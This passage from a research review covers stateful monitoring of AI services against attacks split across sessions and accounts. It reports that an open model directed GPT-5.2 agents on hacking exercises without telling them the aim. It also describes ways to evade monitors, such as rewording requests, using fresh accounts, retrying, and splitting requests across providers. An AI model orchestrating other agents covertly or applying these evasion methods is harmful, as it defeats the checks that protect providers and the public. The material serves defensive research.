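*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each session a suspicion score and groups it with similar sessions from other accounts. The system adds up the highest scores in each group, so several moderate scores can trigger a review that none would trigger alone. A language model then reads the group's most suspicious sessions together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

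The team tested this on attacks in which an open model, gpt-oss-120b, directed several GPT-5.2 agents without telling them the aim. The open model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises by itself and 37% to 40% of them with the agents' help. The table compares the clustering system with a monitor that reads sessions separately:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
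|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate sessions | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate sessions | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering helped at both ratios. About 99% of traffic had almost no added delay because the language model rarely ran. Both monitors did worse with more harmless traffic, and real services may have many thousands of harmless conversations for each harmful one. The refusal rates are several times higher than TwinGate's, although the two teams used very different data.

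Six testers spent two months attacking the system with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or using different vocabulary could scatter an attack over several clusters, so the team changed the system to search related clusters too. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt under different accounts.

### When nothing connects the accounts

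TwinGate's lead author later examined how well any such system could work. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sends every part from a new account and combines the answers elsewhere. Unrelated people could have sent the same requests, and nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases.

Suppose an attack needs three pieces of code, and harmless users request the same pieces 20, 10 and 40 times. A provider that can't tell the attacker's requests from the others can always stop the attack by refusing everybody who asks for the second piece, at a cost of ten harmless refusals. Refusing them all with a probability of one half costs five on average and stops the attack half the time. Sun and colleagues prove that no system can do better if the attacker has one attempt at each piece. The lowest possible success rate for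 the attacker is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the expected number of harmless requests for these pieces that the system refuses, and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. In the example, D is ten.

The provider can do better if it can recognise harmless users. In one simulation, harmless users kept stable accounts while attackers used new ones. A system that refused to give certain pieces to new accounts stopped every attack while refusing about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. When harmless users also had new accounts, the system had to refuse 17.5% of those requests to stop every attack.

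Retries removed most of this advantage. With refusals of harmless requests limited to 1%, attacks in the favourable simulation succeeded 37% of the time after two attempts at each piece and 92% after sixteen. An attacker who is refused knows to try something else, but the provider can't tell from the refusal alone whether the request came from an attacker.

The team then tested ten policies, including no defence at all, on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. A policy was allowed to refuse at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On kinds of task the defences hadn't encountered, every policy within these limits let at least 99% of attacks through on the first attempt and all of them by the second. Most of the language-model judges were small, but better judges wouldn't have solved the problem, because even a policy that knew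 exactly which piece each request supplied had to refuse more than 22% of the matching harmless requests to stop every attack.

TwinGate also did poorly here, as the setting that met both limits blocked nothing. However, this run cut off part of the text that TwinGate's encoders should have read, so it isn't a fair measure of the original system. The original study also had few harmless users who wanted the same things as the attackers, while the later one deliberately included many. When the team reduced matching harmless requests to one per attack request, the best policy within the limits held first-attempt attack success to 40%, but success rose to 84% with five attempts.

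Comparing requests across all users could therefore help a great deal against an attack that needs something few honest people ask for, but much less against one built from ordinary programming tasks.

### What account checks can add

Providers already investigate accounts. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign partly by connecting evidence from separate sessions. In its February 2025 threat report, OpenAI described people using its models at every stage of fraudulent job applications, from cover letters to interview answers. A request for a cover letter is harmless by itself, so the evidence of fraud came from the pattern of use. Anthropic's Clio groups millions of conversation snippets by subject and can reveal coordinated abuse, but Brown and colleagues point out that its developers published no measurements of how well this works.

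Vetting customers gives the provider information that isn't in the requests. For example, a security firm with vetted access to Mythos can do work that Fable would block. This resembles the simulation in which harmless users had recognisable accounts. The provider can be stricter with unvetted users because legitimate specialists have another way to get access. But small firms and independent researchers may struggle to qualify, and attackers have more reason to steal a vetted account.

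Checking every customer's identity or payment details would make new accounts more expensive. Brown and colleagues note that banks already have to identify their customers, and that model providers could build on those checks. They also suggest that an attacker who keeps changing accounts may create an unusual pattern the provider can detect. However, the 3,500 fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaign show that a well-funded group can obtain accounts in bulk. Identity checks would probably stop more amateurs than state-sponsored groups, and would deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

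### Privacy, retention and sharing

Stateful monitoring requires a provider to keep data that it could otherwise delete. The buffer in the BSD work needs only 30 prompts per user, but it keeps the ones that look worst. For a harmless user, these might be questions about drugs, violence or an illness, without the conversations that explained them. A leak would therefore be more damaging than one might expect from so little data. An inventory like Magnet's needs only a list of components, but that list could count against a person for years.

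TwinGate doesn't need to know who sent a request, which helps protect privacy, although its vectors still record roughly what each request was about. One graphics processor can hold vectors for about 6 million requests, or an hour of traffic at TwinGate's top speed. Sun and colleagues found that merging similar vectors kept most of the accuracy with storage for only a quarter of the traffic, which would extend this to about four hours. A larger database could hold more, but keeping vectors longer weakens privacy, and an attacker can still wait longer between requests.

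None of these systems can see requests sent to another company. Sharing records between providers would help against an attacker who takes one part from each, or against a platform that sends one company the requests another would refuse. It would also expose customers' confidential work to competitors, and a false flag at one company could lead all of them to cut off a customer. If only one flag in 201 is correct, sharing unconfirmed flags would mostly spread mistakes. Companies could limit these harms by sharing only the details of attacks that investigators have confirmed, though this would usually be too late to stop the first attack.

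Even full sharing would leave out models that attackers run on their own computers. Russinovich and colleagues still expect monitoring across sessions to make attacks harder, since the attacker needs more identities and must send fewer requests from each. They recommend that anyone testing such a monitor state which accounts and providers it covers, and test attacks that extend beyond them.
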